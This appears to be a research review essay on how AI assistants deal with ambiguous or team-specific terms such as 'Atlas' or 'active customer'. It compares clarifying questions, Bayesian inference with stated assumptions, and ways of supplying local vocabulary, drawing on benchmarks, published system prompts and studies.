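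- Linguistic ambiguity comes from the words or grammar, as in "Please tell me about the seal".
- Intent ambiguity leaves the goal unclear, as in "Help me write a report".
- Contextual ambiguity leaves open which person, place or time the user means.
- Epistemic ambiguity concerns what user and model each know, as in "You remember the new update, right?"
- Interactional ambiguity arises when the user's own replies are vague, contradictory, wrong or off the subject.

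The first four supplied 1,020 opening queries, and six simulated users continued each one, giving 6,120 dialogues of two or three turns. One user answers precisely and another refuses to say more, and in both cases the model should get on with the task. The other four give vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong replies, so the model should ask again.

Ten models, from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to small versions of Llama and Qwen, chose correctly between asking and answering in 58% to 77% of cases across the six users. They scored between 53% and 89% on the opening query, where the right choice was to ask, and between 21% and 80% by the third turn. The smallest Qwen model fell from 87% to 21%, which means it usually asked once and then answered regardless of what the user had said. Luo and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards answering too soon.

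That describes some of the ten models better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right at least 83% of the time with each of the four difficult users. They were right only 37% and 49% of the time, respectively, after a precise answer, because they kept asking questions when they already had the information they needed.

Even the lowest score on opening queries is several times the rate of asking that Zhang, Bao and colleagues found. This is probably because Luo and colleagues' task had the model choose between asking and answering, while Zhang, Bao and colleagues gave the models only the request. *Knowing but Not Showing* is consistent with this explanation. Models can often tell that a request is ambiguous when prompted to consider it, but by default they answer.

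### Why training may discourage questions

Developers usually turn a text predictor into an assistant in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns from comparisons showing which of several replies people or another model rated higher.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the way people compare replies is at fault. Raters typically read a conversation and rank possible next replies. They can judge an answer at once, but the value of a question depends on what happens next, which they never see. In the paper's example, a user asks something about football, and GPT-4 and Gemini each assume one meaning of "football".

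Suppose six of ten raters take "football" to mean American football and the other four take it to mean soccer. A direct answer about American football satisfies six of them. Asking "Which football do you mean?" gives none of them an answer yet, so the direct answer scores higher. If the raters could reply to the question and read the response that followed, asking might satisfy all ten.

Zhang, Knox and Choi say they are speculating about this cause. *Grounding Gaps* provides more direct evidence. Shaikh and colleagues put Mistral 7B through both stages and saved ten versions of the model during each. Supervised fine-tuning did not detectably change how closely the timing of the model's grounding acts matched people's. The match got worse as preference training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements. Llama models trained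 on preferences from real people lost about 40% of their agreement with human timing. Their grounding acts also became 7% or 12% less frequent, depending on the training method.

The researchers also searched the preference data used for Mistral and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. This fits the argument, but the ratings in that dataset came from a model, so they don't show what people prefer. The search also counted every kind of question, including any that only offered more help.

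The case is weaker for clarifying questions than the correlations suggest. They appeared in about 0.5% of Mistral's emotional support messages after supervised fine-tuning and 0.9% after preference training, a difference within the margin of error, compared with 3.1% of the human supporters' messages. Preference training may have made the timing of these questions worse, but it can't have made them rare, because they were already rare after supervised fine-tuning.

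Zhang, Knox and Choi compared ways of choosing among clarifying questions. A scoring model trained on ratings of single replies clearly helped one of three language models and made little difference to the other two. Choosing questions by whether they led to the right answer a turn later helped all three. These results support their claim that single-reply ratings are a poor way to identify useful questions. They are weaker evidence on whether such ratings stop a model from asking at all.

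Zhang, Bao and colleagues also blame training, arguing that models can already ask and only need encouragement. When they told the model Qwen3.5-27B to ask about missing information, it did so on 47% of the vaguest requests, up from 2%. But it also asked on 43% of the complete requests, up from 1.6%, so the instruction made it ask far more often while hardly improving its ability to tell when it should.

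Local senses add a difficulty that none of these studies tested. A rater from outside the manager's firm would also read "active customer" in the default sense, so 1,310 would look like a good answer. Showing the rater another turn of the conversation wouldn't help unless that turn contained the firm's definition. Preference training could therefore reward answers that use the wrong sense, even if raters didn't mind clarifying questions.

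### Requests that look complete

Nearly all this evidence concerns visibly vague requests. Rifts includes "What causes tailbone pain?" and pieces of code with no instructions, and Zhang, Bao and colleagues made their requests vague on purpose. The questions about Atlas and active customers do not look vague, so a model that was willing to ask for clarification might still answer both without checking.

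A few test items come closer to cases where a user's word does not have its usual meaning. "I need to remove a heart", from Rifts, could refer to a shape in a drawing or a symbol in an app, but the request is so short that it obviously needs explaining. In ClarifyMT-Bench's questions about words with several meanings, such as "seal", models asked for clarification at the first turn between 28% and 92% of the time, but those are ordinary dictionary meanings. "The new update" does refer to something only the user knows about, but the accompanying phrase "You remember" shows that the model is missing information.

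In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked language models, in German, whether voters had discovered that a party held a position when it held the opposite one. Such questions look complete but rest on a false assumption, which a cooperative listener who knew the party's position would correct before answering. GPT-4o rejected the assumption in 38% of its responses and went along with it in 41%, and the rest were unclear. Small Llama and Mistral models rejected it in 21% and 10% of responses, respectively.

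Ignorance only partly explains why models failed to reject false assumptions. The researchers also asked about each position directly, six times. Even when GPT-4o answered correctly all six times, it consistently rejected the false assumption in only 53% of cases. It also did better on direct questions when the right answer was yes (90%) than when it was no (64%). Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models may be copying a human habit of avoiding contradiction to spare others embarrassment.

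So a model can miss a hidden mismatch even when it has the knowledge to catch it. The engineer's assistant would find the mismatch even harder to catch, because everything it knows about Atlas, the database, is consistent with the request. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) found a similar limit in text chats where people helped one another with Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Language models could identify obvious cases where differing assumptions had disrupted a conversation, but they struggled with subtler ones that depended on context or technical knowledge.

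Someone who favours checking could reply that an assistant needn't wait until it has a doubt, and could instead confirm any name in a work request that nobody has explained. This rule would catch Atlas, but also many names that mean what the assistant thinks they mean, and each extra question takes up the user's time. It would miss "active customer", which isn't a name. To catch that as well, the rule would have to cover ordinary words, and the assistant would then have something to ask about in almost every request.

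## The case for inferring the meaning and going ahead

Another view is that a capable assistant should work out the most likely meaning from context, look up what it can, and interrupt the user with a question only when it has no other way to proceed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for their models that lean this way, and a theory of how people interpret unfamiliar speakers supports this view.

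### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) contains the instructions that the company places before every conversation in its Claude apps. In the "acting_vs_clarifying" passage of the 16 April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude that people who leave out minor details usually want "a reasonable attempt now" rather than questions first. Claude should ask first only when it cannot answer at all without the missing information, as when someone mentions an attachment that isn't there. If a search, a calendar or another tool might settle the ambiguity, Claude should try that before asking.

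Under this rule, Claude would ask neither the engineer nor the manager a question, because it could answer both requests as written. Anthropic limits the rule to minor details, and the definition of an active customer is hardly minor when it changes the answer from 1,310 to 2,040. But Claude could apply that limit only if it realised that the manager had left the definition open.

Anthropic's later prompts are shorter on this point. The Claude Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September 2026, published in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), omits the April passage. It keeps a shorter form of one sentence from the April prompt, under which Claude should try to address even an ambiguous query before asking questions. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) shows the same cut in the older model's prompt. The versions of 30 October and 9 November 2026 omit the passage, keep the sentence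 and allow at most one question per response. The 9 November prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has the same sentence and limit.

Anthropic has not necessarily changed its mind. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to extra blocks of unpublished instructions, which Anthropic adds when particular features are on. The April passage may still be in such a block, or Anthropic may have found that newer models behave this way without it. The published prompts also apply only to the chat apps, not to developers using Claude through its programming interface, and by November Anthropic was listing newer models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

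The autumn prompts for Opus 4.7 are more specific about looking things up than the April one. If a user says "my team" and Claude has no record of which team that is, Anthropic tells it to search its available tools instead of asking. "Did my team win last night" may take two searches, one to find out which team the user follows and one to get the score. This works because "my team" openly refers to something about the user, so Claude can tell that it is missing a fact, which it can't tell from the word "Atlas".

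Anthropic generally prefers that Claude attempt an answer, but it also makes exceptions when a wrong guess could do serious harm. In the October and November prompts, if a user says that a medicine is for a child and gives neither age nor weight, Claude must ask for both, because the dose depends on them and a small error could hurt an infant.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document about how its models should behave, gives more attention to stated assumptions. Under the version of 27 October 2025, a model that is unsure what the user wants should offer "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. A robust answer is presumably one that holds up on several readings. If a user says Atlas is slow, for example, "find out what runs at the end of the month before you change anything" is sensible advice whether Atlas is a database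 or a billing service.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator thezvi lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in an earlier version of the Spec. Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, and context alone can override them, so a user who is plainly in a hurry might get an answer with no assumptions stated.

OpenAI also tells its models to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, to avoid trivial questions, and to take account of background knowledge and the user's history. The first is a good starting point for goals, but OpenAI doesn't extend it to vocabulary. A model that did would assume the usual meaning of a word and misread the manager, whose firm doesn't use "active" as the average firm does.

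It calls for more caution when a model acts on the world. In one of its examples of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. When goals are unclear in this kind of work, the model should limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause.

These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, which is different from what the models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026) says that the Spec is partly a target and that current models don't fully meet it. The wording may also have changed since October 2025, because OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* said the company would not write a post about every update.

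### Why an attempt may be better than a question

An attempt gives the user something to react to and shows how the assistant understood the request, so it can partly serve as a clarifying question while making progress. If the engineer asks about Atlas, meaning something other than the database, and gets three lines about database indexes, they lose a few seconds and learn exactly what the assistant thought they meant. A question would have taken about as long, and most users, who did mean the database, would have had to answer it unnecessarily.

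Models that ask more also tend to ask at the wrong times. Zhang, Bao and colleagues found that the model they had told to ask began questioning complete requests. An assistant that did this all day would soon annoy people. It might also lead them to approve questions without reading them, which would be worse because the questions would then offer no protection. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions over and over may get into the habit of confirming everything.

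The case for inferring the meaning gets stronger as tasks get longer. Someone who hands over a day's work doesn't want to stay at the keyboard to settle each detail, and OpenAI accepts that requiring explicit approval for every step would often be impractical.

Supporters can also point to better models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 프롬프팅*, a guide to writing instructions for the model, presents Fable 5 as able to handle problems that were too complex, too long or too ambiguous for earlier models. Anthropic is describing its own product, but a stronger model plausibly makes better use of the clues in a request.

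Intelligence alone isn't enough for a model to work out what a particular team calls its billing service, though. OpenAI observes that an assistant can rely only on what it sees in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. It adds that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models grow more capable and act more on their own. Models that guess better are more useful, but people also trust them with work where a wrong guess does more damage.

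### Interpreting someone whose vocabulary is uncertain

The theory behind this view treats interpretation as Bayesian inference. A listener starts with some probability for each thing the speaker might mean and adjusts it based on what the speaker says. The simplest versions assume that both people give words the same meanings. Some psychologists and linguists have dropped that assumption and added what they call lexical uncertainty, the listener's probability distribution over the word meanings this speaker may be using.

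One way to write it is

P(meaning | word, context) ∝ P(meaning | context) × Σ P(vocabulary) × P(word | meaning, vocabulary)

A vocabulary here is one possible set of pairings between words and meanings. For each vocabulary the speaker might have, the listener estimates how likely the speaker would be to choose this word for this meaning. The listener then adds up these estimates, giving more weight to the vocabularies that such a speaker is more likely to have.

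*Shades of confusion* (Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) gives the example of "trial", which means the presentation of a stimulus to a cognitive psychologist, a clinical study to a doctor, and a court appearance to a lawyer. A listener who knows the speaker's job can give more weight to that profession's vocabulary before hearing anything else, and one who doesn't can keep all three vocabularies open until the conversation makes one more likely. The same process explains how partners come to share a name for something, because each exchange changes how likely the listener thinks each vocabulary is, and the listener starts the next exchange from there.

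To test whether people have such uncertainty, Murthy and colleagues used colours instead of words. Nearly everyone associates lemons with the same colour, while the colour associated with fairness varies much more from person to person. They chose 200 concepts, half concrete and half abstract. Each of 485 people in the United States saw 40 of these and clicked on whichever of 88 colour chips they most associated with each one. Participants then repeated the task with the same 40 concepts, this time also rating how strongly they expected other people to share their choice.

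Having each person pick a colour twice separates two possible reasons for disagreement about a concept like fairness. Each person may have one fixed colour for it, which differs between people, in which case everyone would pick much the same chip both times. Or each person may be unsure and spread some probability over many colours, in which case individuals should also be inconsistent in their own choices for the concepts that people disagree about. Murthy and colleagues found the second. Associations varied more for abstract concepts, the variation showed up as uncertainty within each person, and this uncertainty allowed people to predict accurately whether others would share their association.

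In a second experiment, pairs of people had to communicate concepts using only colour chips. Accuracy was low at first for concepts that people associate with different colours, then rose quickly as the pairs formed their own conventions. Murthy and colleagues conclude that people cope with this variation by keeping a well-calibrated uncertainty about their partner and adapting.

This is good evidence that people can represent doubt about a signal's meaning. It is weaker evidence for going ahead on the first attempt, when accuracy was low. People who knew their partner might see fairness differently still didn't know which colour the partner would choose, and needed several exchanges to settle on one.

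The finding also seems to conflict with the study by Marti and colleagues, whose participants were poor judges of how many people agreed with them. The tasks may explain the difference. People asked for the colour of fairness can see that there is no obvious answer, whereas nothing about the word "finch" suggests that people disagree over what finches resemble. If so, people judge agreement well when a word feels uncertain but badly when it feels familiar, as "active customer" does.

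### Working out Atlas

Suppose the engineer's message also mentions that invoices are going out late. An assistant that reasons this way assigns a prior probability of 0.9 to "Atlas" meaning the cloud database and 0.1 to "some meaning I do not know". It estimates that someone writing about the database would mention invoices 2% of the time, and that someone using "Atlas" for something of their own would do so 40% of the time.

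| Reading of "Atlas" | Prior | Chance of mentioning invoices | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud database | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.31 |
| Some meaning I do not know | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.69 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.058. The unknown meaning started with a probability of one in ten, but one word has made it more than twice as likely as the database meaning.

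The prior is higher than the 2% used in the earlier Atlas example for all meanings other than the database. That figure described technical writing in general, but lexical uncertainty concerns this speaker, and an engineer discussing a private system is much more likely than the average writer to use a name that only colleagues know. With a 2% prior, the same mention of invoices would raise the probability of the unknown meaning only to 29%, and the assistant would still favour the database. Since the clue is 20 times as likely under the unknown meaning, that meaning becomes the more probable one only if its prior is above about 4.8%.

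The 0.4 is also doubtful. An assistant can estimate what people say about the database because it has read thousands of such messages. For a thing it can't identify, it has to average over everything a team might call Atlas, including a server, a client, a meeting room and a research project. Most of these have nothing to do with invoices. If the average were 0.05, the probability of the unknown meaning would rise only to 0.22.

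Even at 0.69, the assistant has learned only that Atlas probably isn't the database. It can guess from the invoices that Atlas has something to do with billing, but it doesn't yet know what the system does or why it is slow. If the assistant can search the team's files for "Atlas", a page about the billing service may settle the matter without taking any of the engineer's time. If it has nothing to search, it must ask or give an answer that would hold for almost any system.

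### A meaning the model never considers

If the assistant assumes that Atlas is the database, it gives the unknown meaning a prior of zero. The product for the unknown meaning is then 0 × 0.4 = 0, and the product for the database is 1 × 0.02 = 0.02. The total is also 0.02, so the probability that Atlas means the database is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1.

If the assistant gives the unknown meaning a probability of zero, no clue can raise it. Even if the engineer's next remark were a million times as likely under the unknown meaning as under the usual one, zero multiplied by a million would still be zero. The assistant would easily find another explanation for the invoices, such as that the company stores them in the database. It would take each surprising detail as a new fact about the database.

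A language model's probabilities for the next word are never exactly zero, so the prior of zero represents a meaning that the model never includes among its options. A very small prior has nearly the same effect. If the prior is one in a thousand, the mention of invoices raises the probability of the unknown meaning to only about 2%. Three independent clues of that strength would raise it to 89%, but an engineer who wants a quick answer seldom supplies that many.

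The main weakness of this view is that inference can only choose among the candidate meanings a model already has. "Active customer" is a much better case for inference than Atlas, because a broadly trained model has already been exposed to the rival definitions, and a clue in the manager's records could shift the probabilities between them as the theory predicts.

Reserving some probability for an unknown meaning is a partial remedy, but the amount has to be large enough to affect what the assistant does. An assistant that reserved a tenth for every word, including ordinary ones like "invoice", "slow" and "month", would find reasons for doubt everywhere. It would have to reserve more for the kinds of words that teams commonly reuse, such as capitalised names, than for other words.

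An assistant could search the team's files for every capitalised name the user mentions, even when it has no doubt about the meaning. Unlike confirming every name with the user, this takes none of the user's attention, and it can turn up a meaning the assistant would never have thought of. In the autumn prompts for Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude to search its tools freely before concluding that something is unavailable. But an assistant that assumes Atlas means the database doesn't think anything is unavailable, so this instruction wouldn't prompt it to search.

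### The stated assumption as a safeguard

A guess may be wrong, so the case for going ahead depends on stating the assumption. If the definition is given with the figure of 1,310, the manager has only a few more words to read if the definition is right, and can see the error if it is wrong. This does not guarantee that the correction will then take effect.

In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to book a business trip to London, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and to put everything through "my saved travel account". In the reply OpenAI approves of, the assistant sets out its plan before booking anything. It assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, proposes a budget of $4,000, and says it will finish within 24 hours. The user mentioned none of these, and can now correct any of them.

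The plan also includes the line "Use your saved travel account for all bookings", which repeats the user's phrase. If the user has a personal account and a company one, and uses the phrase for the company one, the line would look right to them even if the assistant had the personal account in mind. A stated assumption reveals the assistant's reading only if it puts the doubtful word into other terms. "I'll look into why Atlas is slow" would reassure the engineer without showing what the assistant thinks Atlas is. With "I'll look into why your Atlas database cluster is slow", the engineer could see the mistake.

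Some of Anthropic's instructions could make it harder for Claude to show how it has understood a word. In the November prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic tells Claude generally to avoid quoting or paraphrasing the user's message unless asked, because doing so can seem rude, and to keep caveats brief. There are good reasons for both instructions, but paraphrasing is one of the easiest ways to show how a word has been understood, and a model that follows the instruction against it closely may leave out the phrase that would have revealed a mismatch.

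A more serious problem is that an assistant can state only the choices it knows it has made. If it never considered another meaning for Atlas, it can't report that it assumed Atlas was the database. It might still list several assumptions about the database, such as that the cluster runs on dedicated machines and that traffic peaks at the end of the month. An engineer who saw such a careful list might well trust the answer more.

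The chance that a stated assumption catches a mismatch is roughly the product of three probabilities: that the assistant recognises it has made a choice, that it describes the choice clearly enough to reveal the error, and that the user reads the description and notices the error. For "active customer", these might be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which gives about 0.65. For Atlas, the first might be 0.05, so even with perfect wording and a perfectly attentive user, a stated assumption would catch only one mismatch in twenty. Stating assumptions therefore works well for words whose meaning the assistant recognises as variable, but is almost useless for the name collisions where inference is also least reliable.

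Caution about irreversible actions doesn't have this limitation, because it can help even when the assistant doesn't know which word it has misread. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the approved reply proposes archiving them instead so that the user can get them back. If the user works in marketing and means only advertisements from other companies, the assistant might also archive drafts of the user's own campaigns, but the user could restore them. Such caution protects mailboxes and files, but it does little for the manager's count. Once 1,310 is in the report to the board, only someone who knows the firm's definition is likely to notice the error.

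## The case for supplying the local vocabulary

On another view, the assistant mainly lacks the local knowledge that a new analyst at the manager's firm would pick up within a few weeks. The best solution is then to supply that knowledge, as a firm might give new employees a list of its terms. An assistant that already has the team's vocabulary needs to guess and ask less. The vocabulary can come from a glossary, a search of the team's documents, a memory of past work or further training.

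### Glossaries and document search

A short glossary can go in full into the instructions that the model receives with every request, so no lookup is needed. If the glossary is long, software can find which of its terms appear in a request and copy only those entries into the prompt.

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes a careful version of this for AI agents that work with equipment data. Each vocabulary entry includes a definition, the equipment and revisions it applies to, the passage that authorises it, a version number and the name of the person responsible. The label DISCH, for example, may mean the discharge side of a mixing box on one air handler and a position after the coil on another, a difference that a single definition would hide.

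Document search doesn't require anyone to write definitions. Software cuts the team's files into passages and stores each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It also computes an embedding for the request, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and pastes their text into the prompt. The engineer's message might retrieve a passage from a design document for the billing service, and the prompt would then include "Atlas runs the monthly invoices". Some products run this search on every request, while others run it only when the model issues a search call.

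### Memory of past work

An assistant can also learn a term from earlier jobs. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve*, built a memory for agents that answer questions about databases. After each job, the system stores the user's request, everything the agent did, whether the result was right, and any facts that the conversation settled. When a new request arrives, the system compares its embedding with those of the stored requests:

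similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A trained selector then chooses among the closest matches, and the chosen memories go into the agent's prompt before it starts work. A second store supplies short hints during the job, such as how an earlier agent recovered from a similar error. Agents with this memory succeeded more often, and in fewer turns, than agents with no memory or with retrieval by similarity alone.

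If the manager had once corrected the figure of 1,310, the contract rule would be among the stored facts. Next month's question about active customers would probably be similar enough to retrieve it. The assistant wouldn't need to suspect that "active" had a special meaning, which makes memory especially attractive for familiar words.

Raghavan, Nychis and Murty (2026), in *X-SYNTH*, collect much more. Their system records what employees do on their computers, including the application, the text on the screen, the action and the time spent. From these records, it builds a profile of each person's habits. Given a question, it uses the profile to decide which signs of attention matter, such as long reading or repeated visits, and ranks each item by

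weight = attention score × relevance to the question

The model receives the highest-ranked items with notes on why the system chose them.

In an example published in May 2026, a seller called Kev received an email headed "Create FZ for PO", with a contract attached. Claude Opus 4.6, working directly from the record of Kev's activity, understood the account and the email thread but flagged both abbreviations as unknown. It considered whether FZ was a document type, a system or a process step, then concluded that there was no new business opportunity to file. X-SYNTH drew on 47 earlier interactions and inferred that FZ stood for "Formal Zone", the sales platform's term for a new opportunity record. It also inferred from earlier messages that PO meant purchase order, and recommended filing the opportunity.

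This is a favourable case for supplying vocabulary, because FZ, like Zembrik, had no usual meaning to mislead Claude.

The authors work for Workfabric AI and were testing their own system. They used 210 cases in which a seller had gone on to file an opportunity. Claude alone identified 20 of these opportunities, and Claude with X-SYNTH identified 130. False suggestions fell from 50 to 30. (The paper gives Claude's original false-lead rate as 90.5%, but 50 false leads out of 70 is about 71%.)

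Raghavan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to company vocabulary, but they didn't measure its effect separately. In another of their examples, X-SYNTH had four days of records while Claude on its own had one day, and the extra records could have helped even if every word had been familiar. They used data from only five employees and didn't compare X-SYNTH with a glossary. A single line explaining FZ might have helped Claude just as much, without recording anyone's screen.

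### Further training

Developers can also continue training a model on a company's own material. The vocabulary then becomes part of the model, so the system doesn't have to retrieve a definition or add one to the prompt. This training changes a word's default sense, so after enough internal documents about the billing service, a model might take "Atlas" to mean that service unless something pointed to the database.

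*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google adapted its Gemini model to its internal engineering work. One aim was a chatbot that could understand questions about internal products, many of which have proprietary names. The training material contained about a trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and included code, reviewers' comments, technical documents and engineers' questions and answers.

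In September 2025, Google ran a blind experiment with 29,000 developers, some using the adapted model and others the ordinary one. The adapted model needed 23% fewer rounds on average to do what a developer asked, and its accepted code survived into final submissions at a 17% higher rate. Developers with the ordinary model needed more rounds to get Google's internal build rules and imports right.

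These results support giving a model internal knowledge, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from names. Kini and colleagues also didn't directly compare this approach with document search, which they say gives mixed results that depend on the quality of the retrieval.

Further training can damage a model's other skills. Google's first attempt reduced the model's score on a data science test from 45.8% to 11.9%. Starting from an earlier stage of Gemini's training and mixing some of the original training data back in raised the score to 39.0%. Few firms have a trillion tokens of internal material, and even Google would need to train the model further whenever a team renamed a system.

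### One question, two queries

Database questions are the best-measured case, because the assistant must turn each request into a precise query whose result researchers can check. The manager's question about active customers could become either of these queries in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '12 months';

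SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM contracts
WHERE signed_date IS NOT NULL;
```

The query on orders returns 1,310 and the query on contracts returns 2,040. Both run without an error.

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) formally defines such cases. In its notation, f(q, D, K) is the set of queries that correctly answer a question q, given a database D and supplied knowledge K. The question is ambiguous if the set contains two or more queries that can return different results, and unanswerable if the set is empty. If K contains nothing about active customers, both queries above belong to the set. Adding "an active customer has a signed contract" removes the query on orders. In these terms, supplying vocabulary means adding to K until only one query is left.

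Two of their categories describe what can still go wrong. *Missing User Knowledge* covers requests such as "List the students in my department", where the answer depends on a fact about the user. *Conflicting Knowledge* arises when K has more than one definition of the same thing, such as a student's performance defined both as their average grade and as an average weighted by course credits.

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a missing definition from one that exists but isn't linked to the user's phrase. A user may ask for the "Impact Score" when the knowledge base has an entry for "Artist Impact Score". The assistant can look through the entries and recognise the right one. In other tasks, the researchers removed an entry. One user asks which items need "urgent care" and, when questioned, explains that this means ranking them by AVS. The definition of AVS is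 the one removed, so the assistant has to ask again.

The same distinctions apply to the manager's question:

| What the firm's knowledge base holds | What the assistant must do |
|---|---|
| "Active customer: has a signed contract" | Apply the definition |
| "Active account: has a signed contract" | Recognise that this entry covers the manager's phrase |
| No relevant entry | Get the definition from the manager |
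| Different definitions from sales and finance | Find out which one applies here |

The full BIRD-Interact benchmark has 600 tasks with about four ambiguities each. Every task consists of a request and a follow-up, and a language model plays the user. In the conversation setting, the model receives the knowledge base at the start and can ask a limited number of questions. In the agent setting, it has to decide for itself when to look up a definition, inspect the database, ask the user or submit a query. These are the scores of three of the seven models tested:

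| Model | Conversation: first request | Conversation: both requests | Agent: first request | Agent: both requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 12.7% |

All seven date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The pattern of failures is more useful. As an agent, GPT-5 completed the first request in 58% of data management tasks but only 16% of business analysis tasks, which Huo and colleagues say depend more on field-specific business logic.

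GPT-5 also received the clarifications that two other models had obtained from the user. Its success rate in the conversation setting rose significantly, so it could often write the query once it had the missing information. This is good evidence for supplying the local vocabulary.

But the models were poor at getting information for themselves. In the agent setting, each action drew on a budget: looking up one definition used 0.5 units, asking the user used 2, and submitting a query used 3. Even so, asking and submitting made up 61% of all actions, and the models rarely opened the knowledge base, which limited how much it could help. The researchers examined 50 failures and traced over 80% of the errors to ambiguities that the model hadn't fully resolved.

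*ABISS* also shows that models often fail to ask for clarification unless they are told what kind of problem a question has. It tested eight open-source models with simulated users who could supply the missing fact. The models asked for clarification in 99.5% of the ambiguous conversations when they were told the kind of problem, but in only 41% when they relied on their own diagnosis. Giving them the correct diagnosis raised the share of ambiguous questions that ended in a correct query from 18% to 32% on one set of databases and from 23% to 40% on another.

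So these models usually wrote the wrong query even when they had the right question to ask and someone to answer it. Sullutrone and colleagues also found that the models did much worse on clear questions that needed a supplied definition than on clear questions that didn't. The questions that needed one may have been harder in other ways too, but a model that has a definition clearly doesn't always use it correctly.

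### Terms with a standard definition

A model may not reliably know the established terms of a team's field, so the team may need to supply those as well as its own inventions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold give evidence of this in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (July 2026). They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software and systems engineering and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing some words. They then asked five models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, whether each definition was correct.

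Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the true definitions but accepted only 75% of them, and it also accepted 37% of the false ones. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accepted 16% of the true definitions and 4% of the false ones, so it did well on the false definitions largely because it rejected almost everything. In sampled explanations, the models often cited faults that correct definitions did not have.

Judging a definition differs from using a word, so someone who uses "demand paging" correctly at work might still quibble with a standard's wording. The researchers also used only one form of prompt. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often models misuse these terms in ordinary work, but better evidence that a team can't assume a model gives a technical term exactly the same meaning they do. Ejaz and colleagues also warn that models tend to misjudge the range of things an underspecified term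 covers.

They advise defining important terms explicitly, including standard ones. They acknowledge that this assumes a model can apply a definition it is given, and whether models keep to those meanings is a separate question.

One of their examples is also relevant to writing glossaries. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". The researchers deleted the quoted words, and GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened definition but restored the missing detail in its own explanation. A model might fill in an incomplete glossary entry in the same way. If the firm's entry said only that an active customer "has a current relationship with us", the model could still take the term to mean someone who has made a purchase in the past twelve months, as it would have without the entry.

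### When the right entry never reaches the model

Whether a supplied definition helps depends on what prompts the assistant to look it up. An assistant that looks up only unfamiliar words would look up FZ but probably not Atlas or "active customer". Matching every word of a request against the glossary avoids this problem, since it doesn't rely on the assistant to recognise which words need looking up. It still fails when the request and the glossary use different words, as when the manager asks how many customers are "live".

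Document search can miss the local sense of a word when another sense is much more common in the files. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) gives the example of "CCS" in medical records, which usually means cubic centimetres. Fewer than 0.1% of mentions refer to a Canadian Cardiovascular Society score. If a search returned ten mentions at random, the chance that even one concerned the score would be about 1%. Real searches should do better because they use the surrounding words. But if the firm's files include the database vendor's manuals, a search for "Atlas slow" could easily return pages about the database and make the assistant more confident in the wrong reading. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) addresses the same problem in searches of scientific papers, where unrelated projects share names.

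The entry may also not exist, because someone has to realise that a word needs one. Employees would probably think to list FZ, which puzzles every newcomer. They are less likely to list "active customer", though it may need an entry more, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their understanding of a familiar word.

A memory of past work avoids this problem only if someone has caught the mistake at least once. The memory that Wang and colleagues built stores whether each job succeeded, which they determined in their experiments by checking the result against the correct answer. The manager had no correct answer to check against and accepted 1,310. A memory that counted acceptance as success would store the query on orders as a good example and supply it again the next month.

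Definitions also go out of date. Suppose the firm decides that customers with long-overdue invoices no longer count as active, and nobody updates the glossary. The assistant would give the manager the wrong figure and cite the official definition, which would make the manager less likely to question it. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* suggests recording which version of the glossary each decision used, so that after a correction people can find the decisions to review. This limits the damage, but someone still has to notice that the entry is wrong.

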